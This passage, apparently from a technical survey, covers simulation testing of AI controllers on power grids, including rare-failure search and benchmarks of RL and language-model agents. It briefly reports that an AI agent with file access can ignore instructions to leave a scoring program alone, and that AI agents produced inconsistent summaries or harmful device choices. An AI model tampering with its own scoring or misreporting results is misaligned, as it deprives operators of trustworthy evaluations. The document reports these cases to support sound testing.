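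Hidden common causes are a problem mainly for methods that rely on recordings. If two fleets of batteries follow the same unrecorded price forecast, they may look like one agent or seem to influence each other. An experimenter with a simulator can give the fleets different forecasts and see whether they still behave alike.

### Cost, and agents that the simulator leaves out

Zac Kenton roughly estimated that the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of variables. A grid with 1,000 devices, each with one ordinary variable and one mechanism, has about 4 million ordered pairs to test. The algorithm as written needs even more computation than this suggests, because it rules out an arrow only after trying every combination of settings of the other variables. With 20 two-valued variables, that is $2^{18}$, or about 262,000, combinations for each missing arrow, and many of them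 would require the learning parts to retrain.

Kenton suggested merging variables to reduce computation. He expected this to preserve the finding that an agent is present, but not the number of agents or the labels. Everitt thought the amount of computation hardly mattered, because the work was mainly valuable for clarifying concepts. A grid company only needs to know whether a few suspects, such as the reactor controller and the largest battery fleets, are agents, so it does not need the full graph. For each suspect, it can reverse one effect, retrain dozens of times with different seeds, and compare the resulting rules.

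The most serious objection is that a simulator contains only the agents that someone put into it. If its builder entered a solar plant as a fixed output curve, the test will classify the plant as a fixed device, whatever its real owner does. A more detailed electrical model, such as an electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation, does not solve this because it can replay the same curve.

For software, the remedy is to connect the supplier's actual program, and the procedure that retrains it, to the simulator. The experimental test could then reveal that a sealed program keeps learning without its buyer's knowledge. People are harder to include. The company can check whether past tariff changes altered how owners responded to a given price, but on the real grid the weather and fuel costs will have changed as well. If the records are unclear, it is safer to assume that the owners will adapt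 and to simulate several ways they might do so.

Nobody appears to have published a test of any of these methods on a realistic simulation of an electricity grid. Kenton and colleagues work through small diagrams, Zarncke's controllers are simple programs, and the other tests use toys, mazes and artificial cells. So nobody knows how often the methods would miss an agent among thousands of interacting devices, or detect one that isn't there.

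The market task in PowerZooJax would be a reasonable starting point, although its grid is far from realistic. Experimenters could let three of its five companies learn and give the other two fixed bidding rules, so they would know which companies are agents before running the test. At the speed Pan and colleagues reached, a hundred retrainings of 5 million steps each would take less than two hours.

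## Searching for rare failures

The reactor controller will work in nearly every simulated run, and testers learn very little from those runs. To find the runs where it fails, engineers use a search program to choose the disturbances. Each search tests only one version of the controller, so a company has to search again after retraining it.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the total probability of failure. A program that does one of these well may do another badly.

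### What to settle before the search

The company first needs a failure condition that the simulator can check on every run. For the reactor controller, a run might count as a failure if the voltage at any substation stays above 440 kV for one second, or if any customer loses supply. A looser condition, such as any voltage above 420 kV, could flag hundreds of harmless runs, making the serious failures hard to find.

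The company then lists the disturbances that the program is allowed to cause. If the list includes short circuits and lost power stations but not late measurements, the program will never find a failure caused by late measurements.

Each disturbance also needs a probability, and so does each combination, because disturbances may not be independent. Suppose that each of two lines fails on one day in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail on the same day one day in a million. If they hang from the same towers, a storm may bring down both on one day in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

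It is best to write all this down before the search starts, because once the search finds an embarrassing failure, people can easily argue that the disturbance that caused it was too unlikely to count.

### Estimating a very small probability

The simplest method draws disturbances at random with their real probabilities and counts the failures. If each run fails with probability $p$, the share of failures in $N$ independent runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. For small $p$, the error relative to $p$ itself is therefore about

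$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}.$$

Estimating the failure probability $p$ with a relative error of 10% requires observing about 100 failures, however rare failure is. If $p$ is one in a million, that means about 100 million runs. At a minute per run, a hundred computers would need almost two years.

Importance sampling gets more failures out of fewer runs. The program draws dangerous disturbances more often than they occur in reality and then corrects for having done so. Let $f(x)$ be the real probability density of a disturbance $x$, $q(x)$ the density the program uses, and $F$ the set of disturbances that cause failure. Then

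$$p = \int_F \frac{f(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[x_i \in F], \qquad w(x) = \frac{f(x)}{q(x)},$$

where the program draws each $x_i$ from $q$. If it draws some disturbance 1,000 times as often as reality does, each failure from that disturbance counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Take a case with a single disturbance: how far demand falls short of the forecast, in standard deviations. Suppose that it follows a standard normal distribution and that the controller fails when it exceeds 4.75, which has a probability of about one in a million. The program now draws from a normal distribution centred on 4.75 instead of 0. About half of the runs fail, and each failure has the weight

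$$w(x) = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-4.75)^2/2}} = e^{11.28 - 4.75x}.$$

A failure at 4.75 counts as about 0.000013 of a failure, and one at 5.75 counts for less than a hundredth of that. The average squared contribution of a run is $e^{4.75^2}\,\Phi(-9.5)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about $6.4p^2$, so the relative error after $N$ runs is $\sqrt{(6.4-1)/N}$, which falls to 10% at about 540 runs.

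This saving depends on already knowing which conditions cause failure. Suppose the controller also fails when demand exceeds the forecast by more than 4 standard deviations, because the voltage then sags. The true probability of failure is then about 33 in a million. But a program that samples around 4.75 will almost never reach −4, so it still estimates one in a million, with an apparent error of 10%.

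A common safeguard is to draw only a share $\alpha$ of the runs from the steered distribution and the rest from the real one. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses such a mixture. The mixture keeps every weight at or below $1/(1-\alpha)$, which limits how far a single failure can distort the estimate, but it does little to reveal a failure region that the steered distribution misses. With $\alpha = 0.5$, about 270 of the 540 runs would follow the real distribution, and the chance that any of them went below −4 would be under 1%.

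Dietrich and colleagues map the failure region before they sample. They use a statistical program to predict which starting conditions lead to failure, and mostly simulate those whose predicted outcomes are least certain, near the predicted boundary of the region. They also simulate some at random, in case there are failures elsewhere.

On some grid problems, engineers know the failure regions from the start. Owen, Maximov and Chertkov (2017), in *Importance sampling the union of rare events*, study grids where supply and demand vary randomly and a failure is too large a difference in voltage angle between two connected nodes. With DC power flow and normally distributed disturbances, they can calculate the probability $P_j$ of each failure on its own. They want the probability that at least one occurs, which is lower than the sum of the $P_j$ if failures can coincide. Their program picks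 a failure at random in proportion to $P_j$, draws a disturbance that causes it, and counts the number $S$ of failures that this disturbance causes in total. The estimate is

$$p \approx \Big(\sum_j P_j\Big) \times \text{average of } \frac{1}{S}.$$

If two failures have probabilities of 2 and 1 in a million, and a fifth of the draws cause both, the average of $1/S$ is 0.9 and the estimate is 2.7 in a million.

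With 10,000 draws, Owen and colleagues estimated a probability below $10^{-22}$ to within about 0.24%. That precision applies only to a simulated grid with linear physics and normally distributed disturbances. The chance that one of these assumptions is wrong is far larger than $10^{-22}$. According to *Adversarially Robust Learning for Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (2021), linear approximations quickly become inaccurate when several lines fail at once.

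Long sequences of disturbances are harder still. The weight of a simulated day is the product of 288 weights, one for each five-minute step. If the program shifts a normal disturbance by half a standard deviation at every step, the average squared weight is $e^{0.25 \times 288}$, or about $10^{31}$. Nearly all the simulated days then contribute almost nothing to the estimate, which depends on a few that the program may never draw. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) report that existing methods do not scale to such problems, and propose one that adapts its disturbances to the system's current state.

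### The most likely path to failure

Engineers who can do without the total probability can look for the single most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. This is called adaptive stress testing (AST). Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, write the objective as

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_t} P(s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_t \in E,$$

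where the $a$'s are disturbances, the $s$'s are states of the simulated system and $E$ is the set of failures. At each step a program called the solver chooses a disturbance, the controller responds and the simulator advances. This makes the search a sequential decision problem, which reinforcement learning can handle. Leaving out optional hints that speed up training, the solver's reward at each step is

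$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the system has failed,} \\ -C & \text{if time runs out without a failure,} \\ \ln P(a_t \mid s_t) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sequence with the highest total reward is also the most likely one. For example, a path to an overvoltage cascade that needs three disturbances with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05 scores $\ln 0.0005$, or −7.6. Another path that needs a single disturbance with a probability of 0.0001 scores −9.2, so the solver ranks the first path higher. The penalty $C$ has to be large. If it were 5, an uneventful run would score about −5, higher than either path, and the solver would learn to cause no failures.

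One common solver, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible disturbance sequences. It spends most of its runs on branches that have scored well but occasionally tries less-explored ones. Another solver trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) gave this network a memory of its earlier choices, so it does not need to read the simulator's internal state. That would help on a grid simulator containing suppliers' sealed component models. They also trained one network for a range of starting conditions, in which a car begins anywhere from 26 to 44 metres from a pedestrian crossing. A grid company could do the same for the range of voltages at the start of an afternoon.

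The total probability of failure may be much larger than the probability of the most likely path to failure. If that path has a probability of 1 in 2,000 and a thousand others have 1 in 10,000 each, the total is about 10%. The solver can also return a path that is more likely than similar paths but not the most likely overall.

AST tends to return the same failure repeatedly, often one that the system under test could not have avoided. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) simulated two cars approaching a crossing with two pedestrians. In all 25 failures that ordinary AST found, a pedestrian moved too close to a car that had already stopped.

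They then rewarded the solver for finding failures whose paths were far from those it had already found. With the same number of search iterations, it found 15 failures of the old type, 4 in which a car braked too little for a pedestrian, and 6 in which the second car followed the first too closely. In a separate test, they counted a collision only if the car had broken a set of formal driving rules for long enough beforehand. In most of these failures, the car behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run.

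Grids have no equivalent of those driving rules. A company could instead rerun each failure with the reactor switching that would have been best in hindsight. If the grid still fails, a better controller would not have helped. The company should still keep a record of the failure, because an extra reactor or a second line might prevent it.

### Starting in a cheap simulator

These searches can take thousands of runs, which is often too many for a detailed simulator. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) describes a method that first finds a failure in a simple simulator and then uses it to guide the search in a detailed one. The detailed search starts ten steps before the end of the original failure, when little can still change. Each time the solver causes a failure, the starting point moves four steps earlier.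 If the starting point has to move back five times in a row without a failure, the program discards the original failure as an error of the simple simulator.

They tried this on a car and a pedestrian at a crossing, with four different shortcuts in the simple simulator.

| Shortcut in the simple simulator | Detailed steps without the method | Simple steps with it | Detailed steps with it |
|---|---|---|---|
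| Time steps five times as long | 44,800 | 25,600 | 19,760 (44.1%) |
| Rounded positions and speeds | 46,800 | 57,200 | 13,320 (28.5%) |
| No filter on the car's noisy measurements | 44,800 | 112,000 | 18,600 (41.5%) |
| Much simpler sensors | 135,000 | 100,000 | 6,330 (4.7%) |

In the first row, the two stages together took 45,360 steps, slightly more than the detailed search alone. The method therefore saves computation only if each step takes much less of it in the simple simulator than in the detailed one, as it would in a phasor simulation compared with an EMT one.

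The solver sometimes cut the number of steps in the detailed simulator even further, to 6.1% in two of the cases, by reusing the network it had trained in the simple simulator. At other times, a reused network found no failure while a fresh one did.

Koren and colleagues acknowledge that some failures in the detailed simulator may have no close counterpart in the simple one. An engineer has to search for those in the detailed simulator from the start. Failures caused by fast inverter controls are an example. They also warn against using the method to estimate the total probability of failure, which it could seriously underestimate.

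### Failures that combine two lines

A power grid with 10,000 lines has about 50 million pairs of lines and 170 billion groups of three. Engineers can check the loss of each line on its own, but there are too many combinations to check them all, so they need to search for the ones that cause failures.

The usual approach is adversarial optimisation. One program sets the generators, a second adjusts the line outages to make the result worse, and they take turns until neither can improve. *Adversarially Robust Learning for Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow* reports finding a harmful two-line outage on a 14-node test grid in about a minute. However, the second program changes the outage in small steps, so it can get stuck on one that is worse than similar outages but not the worst possible.

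Dawson and Fan (2023), in *Adversarial optimization leads to over-optimistic security-constrained dispatch, but sampling can help*, show that adversarial optimisation can make a power grid look safer than it is. They ran it on a simulated 14-node grid until the generator settings withstood all ten outages that the attacking program had found. They then tried a million random outages on the same settings, and the grid broke its voltage or power limits in 17.7% of them.

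Their own method draws outages at random, with a density proportional to

$$p_0(y)\,e^{S(x,y)},$$

where $p_0(y)$ is the real probability density of outage $y$ and $S(x,y)$ is its severity under generator settings $x$. Severity combines the cost of generation with a heavy penalty for broken limits. To draw from this density, the program moves through the possible outages in small steps. Each step goes partly towards outages that are likelier or more severe and partly in a random direction, which helps the program leave one bad outage and find another. Between rounds, the method adjusts the generator settings to cope with the outages found so far.

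On the 14-node grid, the worst outage the search found combined the complete loss of a line to a generator with the partial loss of a second line. None of a million random outages was worse. The new generator settings cost more on average, but they led to about nine times fewer failures from single outages and seven times fewer from double ones.

MIT News reports that the usual methods had identified a single line as the most vulnerable. It also describes a complete blackout caused by two lines failing, which goes further than the paper's simulation. The simulation solves a steady-state power flow and adds up the limit violations, so it cannot show whether a cascade would follow.

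The failures in this experiment were also far from rare. At a failure rate of 17.7%, 20 random outages would have had a 98% chance of exposing the bad settings. The 14-node grid has 20 lines, so an engineer could have tried all 190 pairs. The experiment is good evidence that an optimiser can give false comfort and that a short random test can reveal it, but much weaker evidence that the sampling method would find a one-in-a-million failure on a national grid.

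In the formula, one extra unit of severity counts as much as making the outage 2.7 times more likely, so whoever chooses the units of severity also decides how unlikely a disaster can be before the search neglects it. A companion paper, *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023), notes that the method requires the probabilities of disturbances and finds only failures that the simulator can produce.

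### Adversaries that learn

Some disturbances come from people who adapt to a grid's defences. Fischer, Memmen and colleagues (2018) study this in *Adversarial Resilience Learning* with two groups of learning programs that share a simulated grid. The attackers get a higher reward when the grid performs worse, and the defenders when it performs better. Each side has its own controls and doesn't know the other exists, so a defender sees only unusual readings that could just as well come from the weather. As each side improves, the other has to learn new tactics.

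*Analyzing Power Grid, ICT, and Market Without Domain Knowledge* (Veith, Balduin et al., 2020) proposes extending this to a grid joined to a communications network and a market. The attackers start with no knowledge of how any of these work. If the experimenter rewards them for profit instead of damage, they may discover that they can make money by causing problems without breaking any market rule. This could help a regulator compare draft market rules before anyone trades under them. The paper describes the concept but does not report such a comparison.

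Veith's group at Oldenburg now converts what the defender has learned into a decision tree that shows people which measurements lead to which action. According to the University of Oldenburg's *Putting smart agents through their paces*, training from scratch takes several million simulation steps, and Veith considers field tests on a real grid hardly feasible at present.

A company should exclude the failures a learned attacker finds from its estimate of failure probability. A certain combination of disturbances might occur at random once in a million years, while a capable attacker could produce it on the first attempt. The company should also be careful when the attacker stops winning, because the attacker may have stopped learning. Training several attackers separately, from different random starts, makes that explanation less likely.

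AI can also design the search itself. In *Triggering the Inevitable*, an undergraduate thesis at Princeton, Girma (2026) gave an AI agent the documentation of a robot simulator and a description of a rare failure, and let it run experiments and learn from the results. Once the agent had worked out a method, it caused the failure in one run on average in all three test environments, as reliably as a program with access to the internal code. In one of the environments, a language model that could not run experiments never caused the failure. Because the agent needs a description of the failure, it is better suited to checking whether a suspected failure can happen than to discovering one that nobody has thought of.

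### Sorting failures into modes

A search may return thousands of failures that come from only a few underlying problems. In *Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) sorted the failures of three controllers on a 118-substation grid in Grid2Op. The first controller did nothing. The second rearranged substations when a line reached 95% of its capacity. The third did the same, but from 85% it also steered the grid towards arrangements that suited it overall. Each controller attempted 1,662 simulated weeks ten times. The first failed in 99% of its runs and the other two in about 70%, for a total of 39,635 failures.

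For each failure, the researchers calculated 13 quantities from the grid's state just before the end, such as the number of disconnected lines and the change in generation since the start. They combined these into six measures that kept 85% of the variation. They then grouped the failures using k-means clustering, which places a chosen number of centres among the data, assigns each failure to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps. Five groups fitted the data best.

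| Main feature of the cluster | Does nothing | Rearranges substations | Also acts early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many changed substations | 1,573 (10%) | 7,191 (61%) | 6,676 (58%) |
| Lower customer demand | 4,345 (26%) | 2,239 (19%) | 2,508 (22%) |
| Disconnected lines | 9,225 (56%) | 1,360 (12%) | 1,424 (12%) |
| Much higher generation | 178 (1%) | 121 (1%) | 106 (1%) |
| Higher flow on lines | 1,153 (7%) | 784 (7%) | 752 (7%) |

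The active controllers greatly reduced the failures with many disconnected lines. They change substations often, so their failures will tend to fall into the first cluster whatever the cause. Even the controller that does nothing has 1,573 failures there. The clusters therefore don't show that changing substations caused most of the active controllers' remaining failures.

Each cluster is therefore a candidate failure mode, which by definition must have its own cause. An engineer can test for a cause in the simulator by going back to an hour before the failure, returning the substations to their original arrangement, and running the same disturbances again. If the grid survives in most cases, the rearrangement probably contributed to the failure.

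The clearest single cause of failure was the loss of one particular line, which preceded 4,057 of the failures, about a tenth. An attacker built into the environment disconnected the line, other lines overloaded, and the grid collapsed within three steps. This cause did not appear as a cluster, and Lehna and colleagues noticed it only when they examined which parts of the grid mattered most for predicting failure. They call it a design error and suggest that future versions of Grid2Op may need to let controllers disconnect customers.

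*Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) excludes one line from its controller's checks on single-line losses because an earlier analysis found that losing that line always starts a cascade. This makes sense when the controller is choosing between actions, since none of them would help. A company's safety assessment should still include the failure, because a controller can sometimes prevent it by keeping the line from overloading.

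Lehna and colleagues also trained programs to recognise an approaching failure. The best one predicted one of four outcomes: survival, or failure in 25, 15 or 5 minutes. It was right 82% of the time, or 87% when it only had to predict whether the grid would survive. Its predictions were much less certain 25 minutes before a failure, when it still gave survival an average probability of 38%.

Half of the moments in the test came from grids that survived, but danger is much rarer on a real grid. If one moment in 1,000 were dangerous, and the program were right 87% of the time in both safe and dangerous moments, only about one alarm in 150 would be real. The true figure may be better, because the safe examples in the test came from moments when lines were heavily loaded, and quieter moments are probably easier to recognise as safe.

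### When to stop

For a search that collects failure modes, a sensible time to stop is when new failures keep falling into known modes. A standard estimate, named after the mathematicians Good and Turing, gives the chance that the next failure will belong to a new mode:

$$\frac{\text{number of modes seen exactly once}}{\text{number of failures found}}.$$

If a company has found 200 failures in 12 modes, and 4 of those modes have appeared only once, the chance that the next failure will be of a new mode is about 2% (4/200). This estimate assumes that each failure is an independent draw from the same distribution, so it does not apply to a solver rewarded for finding something new.

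When the company wants a limit on the failure probability, it can keep running until a confidence bound is low enough to support the decision. For the mixture of steered and ordinary runs, Dietrich and colleagues prove that, with confidence $1-\beta$,

$$p \le \bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $\bar Z$ is the weighted estimate and $\hat V$ is the sample variance of the weighted results. On a simulated cruise-control system, this bound approached the true failure probability faster than the standard bound for plain sampling.

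The bound is less helpful for very rare failures. In the example with the threshold of 4.75, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 95% confidence, the last term is about $17/N$, so the bound falls to 2 in a million only after about 17 million runs, although a few hundred are enough for a good estimate. With that many millions of runs, plain sampling would typically give a slightly tighter bound. The bound takes so many runs because it has to hold even if the steered runs never reach a second failure region, like the one below −4.

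The company also has to choose $N$ in advance. If it checks the bound after every batch and stops as soon as the result looks good, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret than one that does. If $N$ plain random runs produce no failure, the Rule of Three limits the simulated failure probability to about $3/N$ with 95% confidence. An AST search that finds no failures gives no such limit, because the solver selects which scenarios to simulate and may miss the ones that fail. No solver can find a failure that the simulator leaves out.

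Engineers can check the search by planting faults for it to find. One engineer gives the simulated controller 20 known defects, one at a time, such as a delayed reading or a wrong voltage limit, and asks a colleague who does not know about them to run the search. If the search misses six, finding nothing in the real controller is weak evidence that it has no defects. Even if the search finds all 20, it could miss up to about 15% of similar defects, and perhaps more of the kinds nobody thought to plant.

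## Testing an AI agent on a simulated grid

A search for rare failures shows how a controller can go wrong, but the grid company also has to decide whether the controller is better than what it uses now. The company does this by running the controller and the alternatives through the same simulated days and comparing the results. AI researchers call such controllers agents, using the word more loosely than Kenton and colleagues do.

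### What a fair test needs

The company first writes down the task and the permitted actions. For example, the reactor controller might have to keep every substation between 380 and 420 kV by switching six reactors, each at most once every five minutes. The test program should block any other action instead of trusting the controller to obey. Trashchenkov (2026) points out in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* that an AI agent with access to a computer's files can ignore a written instruction to leave the scoring program alone.

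Two baselines then run on the same days. The first does nothing, which shows how hard the days are. If the grid survives 95% of them without intervention, an AI controller that raises this to 96% has achieved little. The second is the best simple rule that operators already trust, such as connecting a reactor whenever the voltage passes 415 kV.

The test days must be new to the controller. A trained controller may have adapted to the peculiarities of its training days, and a language model may have read a published test case along with its answer. Trashchenkov publishes a program that generates new cases from a random seed, a number that determines which cases it produces. Whoever runs the test can keep the seed secret, so anyone can inspect the method without learning the cases.

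Chance affects both the simulated days and the training, so the company needs many random seeds for each. If one training run in five produces a dangerous controller, the probability that five runs produce none is $0.8^5$, or 33%.

Finally, the company scores safety and performance separately. In this invented example, it tests three controllers on the same 1,000 unseen days. A perfect day scores 100 and a day with a blackout scores 0.

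| Controller | Average score on days without a blackout | Blackouts | Average score over all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 70 | 40 | 67.2 |
| Expert rule | 90 | 0 | 90.0 |
| AI controller | 95 | 3 | 94.7 |

The AI controller has the best average score even though it blacked out the grid on three days that the expert rule survived. Each blackout puts it 90 points behind the expert rule, a gap it closes in 18 ordinary days. A larger penalty could reverse the ranking only if it brought the score for a blackout day below about −1,570, and people will disagree about the right figure. Reporting the number of blackouts in its own column is simpler.

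Three blackouts against none is still weak evidence that the AI controller is less reliable. If the two controllers were equally likely to fail, all three blackouts would happen under the AI controller one time in eight. A test of 100 days would have had a 74% chance of showing no blackouts. The company can learn more by returning to the moments before each blackout and changing the controller's actions one at a time.

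### Trained controllers

The Learning to Run a Power Network contests gave researchers a common simulator for comparing trained controllers. According to Marchesini and colleagues, however, each entrant chose their own inputs and a very limited set of actions, often with little evidence for the choice. Some also added hand-written rules. These choices made it hard to tell how much of a good result came from learning.

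RL2Grid makes that easier by keeping the inputs and actions the same and testing two of the hand-written rules separately. One rule takes no action while every line is below 95% of its capacity. The other uses those periods to return substations to their original arrangement. The table shows the share of a simulated month that the grid survived when an agent trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, could choose among 50 switching actions. Each figure is the average of five training runs.

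| Simulated grid | PPO alone | With the rule to leave the grid alone | With the rule to restore substations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, maintenance | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, maintenance and random outages | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, maintenance, random outages and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

On the larger grids, no method Marchesini and colleagues tested scored above 0.29, or just under nine days. The rules often mattered more than the learning method. On the smallest grid, the score of a method called DQN rose from 0.07 to 0.86 when a rule required it to leave a healthy grid alone. Since so much of the improvement came from not acting, a controller that never acts would be a useful comparison, but the published results table doesn't include one.

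These averages can also hide rare failures. A survival rate of 0.99 could mean that every run ended seven hours early, or that one run in a hundred collapsed immediately. Marchesini and colleagues also trained a version of PPO with explicit safety limits on the smallest grid. Its runs ended sooner and overloaded lines more severely than those of the versions without limits, perhaps because it had trouble learning the task at all.

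A safety shield is a separate program that simulates each action the controller proposes and blocks the action if it would overload a line. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested one on a 14-node grid that had just lost a line. Over 20 runs of up to 200 steps each, a controller trained with PPO lasted 50 steps on average without the shield and 158 with it. A third controller lasted all 200 steps. It combined the shield with a two-level design, in which a trained policy chooses from a short list of safer actions.

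The shield may have contributed little to that last result, because it blocked only one action in every four runs. The short list let the controller only disconnect a single line or do nothing, so it may have survived mainly by doing nothing. The comparison again has no do-nothing baseline. On a larger grid, even the unshielded policy survived all 200 steps, so that test could not show whether the shield helps the grid survive.

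Malik says the shield guarantees safety at every step, but in the runs that averaged 158 steps, the most heavily loaded line reached 114% of its capacity on average. When the shield blocks an action, it substitutes doing nothing, which cannot relieve a line that is already overloaded. The paper is also a weak source because it gives inconsistent sizes for the larger grid and still contains a drafting note about inserting the figures.

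A shield for the reactor controller would need a simulator that includes voltage relays, because without them the shield could approve an action that starts an overvoltage cascade.

### Language models that use grid software

A language-model agent reads a request in ordinary words, calls engineering programs, reads their results and decides what to do next. In most published tests it runs grid studies and does not switch equipment, so its mistakes would do harm by misleading the engineers who rely on those studies.

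Trashchenkov tested agents on 41 kinds of task, from calculating a short-circuit current to scheduling a battery. A program scores each answer by recalculating the physics, and the agent's explanation doesn't affect the score. An answer that breaks a hard limit scores 0, and the best possible answer scores 1. The table gives the mean scores from June 2026, and newer models have come out since.

| AI model | Software that ran it | Published cases | Unseen cases |
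|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 0.973 | 0.995 |
| Composer 2.5 | Cursor | 0.973 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | OpenCode | 0.951 | 0.973 |
| Kimi K2.5 | OpenCode / Aider | 0.93 / 0.85 | not tested |
| GLM-4.6 | OpenCode / Aider | 0.78 / 0.44 | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | OpenCode / Aider | 0.71 / 0.51 | not tested |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | OpenCode / Aider | 0.66 / 0.53 | not tested |

The software around a model can matter as much as the model, so a company should test the exact combination it plans to use. Each score comes from a single run. GPT-5.5 and Composer 2.5 respected every hard limit in the 41 unseen cases, but by the Rule of Three they could still break a limit in up to 7% of similar cases. The problems were small, and the scoring program did not use a full grid simulator.

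*PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) had agents operate commercial simulators. In one task, the agent had to repair a solar plant's component model, whose control settings were far too high. It could change only four settings and had five attempts. An agent that changed anything else got no credit, even if the component model then passed every test. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all ten sessions, and Haiku 4.5 in nine.

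In another task, agents ranked ten short circuits by severity, simulated the three they thought worst, and evaluated remedies. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in all ten sessions, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in nine, Haiku 4.5 in seven, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in none. A session counted as a success if the agent finished every stage within the rules, whether or not it picked the right three short circuits, which Zhang and colleagues measure separately. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

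GPT-5.5 did much worse when it had to search. In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find the 20 most severe of 1,035 possible double outages on a 39-node grid, using at most 80 simulations. GPT-5.5 found an average of 30% of them across eight sets of operating conditions, compared with 8% for random choice. A simple rule found 52% by ranking pairs of lines by how much power they carried before the outages and simulating the highest-ranked pairs. GPT-5.5 had a tool that produced this ranking.

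Other agents failed in ways that a single score would not show. Command-R simulated 13% of the worst outages but submitted a report in only one of the eight cases, so it got credit for 2%. Qwen3.5 followed a different ranking tool and did no better than random choice.

Mylonas and colleagues also define a false-safe rate, the share of dangerous outages that the agent did not both simulate and report. This measures the error that matters most to a grid operator, but the test has to make a low rate possible for a good agent. In this test, 52 outages counted as dangerous and a report could list only 20, so even a perfect agent would have had a false-safe rate of 62%.

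GridMind, a system from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, takes every figure from a conventional solver to avoid inventing numbers. Jin, Kim and Kwon (*GridMind*, 2025) tested it with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano, o3, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. With all six models, it solved a standard problem of choosing generator outputs on a 118-node grid. When asked for the five most critical lines, five of the models gave the same list and a worst overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini listed one different line and reported a worst overload of 165%.

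*GridMind*, Argonne National Laboratory's article announcing the system, reports consistently correct results across models. But if the two overload figures describe the same thing, either GPT-5 Mini was wrong or the other five models missed the worst outage, because the physics does not depend on the language model. Jin and colleagues had no reference answer for this task, but they could have produced one by simulating the loss of every line.

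In a sample run in their paper, GridMind reported 4,242 MW of demand but only 3,868 MW of generation, which is impossible on an isolated grid. The automatic check still found no violations and rated the solution 7.2 out of 10, though the language model flagged the mismatch and recommended that the user investigate. The generation total probably left out one generator, since the run lists 53 and the test grid has 54. The solver's answer may therefore have been right and the summary wrong, so a tester has to check the final report as well as the solver.

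Grid operators and national laboratories are now connecting agents to the simulators that engineers use. Etingov and Biswas (2026), in *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 access to 21 functions of a commercial simulator. From a single request, an agent set up and ran a short-circuit simulation on a Texas test grid and extracted the results. Etingov and Biswas did not repeat the runs systematically, so their work shows that agents can do such studies but not how often they fail.

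*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes a similar interface that RTE, the French operator behind Grid2Op, built for its own simulator. The interface keeps the simulated grid in memory between requests, so the agent can change something and rerun the study. It also filters out less important limit violations, because the full results are too long for a language model to read at once. A tester should check that the filter never removes an important one.

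An agent completed a study of single outages in preliminary tests, some on grids as large as RTE's own, but Picault and Goubet have not published scores. They plan to test the tools first without a language model, which will help them tell a software fault from an agent's mistake. They then plan to test the agent's complete studies and, finally, its usefulness to RTE's staff.

Language models that control equipment directly can also make errors of judgement that no physics check would catch. In *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, a 2026 study of agents running simulated household devices during a power cut, one agent switched off the fridge as "non-critical". Another kept applying its power-cut rules after the power returned.

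### Many AI operators on one grid

A controller that works well alone may not work well next to copies of itself. Suppose two neighbouring substations are at 422 kV, and each has a controller that connects a reactor above 420 kV and disconnects it below 412 kV. Each reactor lowers the voltage at both substations by 6 kV. One controller alone would bring the voltage to 416 kV and stop. Two acting at the same time bring it to 410 kV, so both disconnect their reactors, the voltage returns to 422 kV, and the cycle starts again.

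*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) studies many operators in a simplified electricity system. It is a working paper from the research organisation RAND. Companies that generate power and companies that buy it for customers take turns choosing an amount of power, and they all lose out when supply and demand don't match. Each company usually picks an amount that pays well but occasionally picks a bad one. AI-enabled companies can choose any possible amount, while the others can choose only amounts close to their current one.

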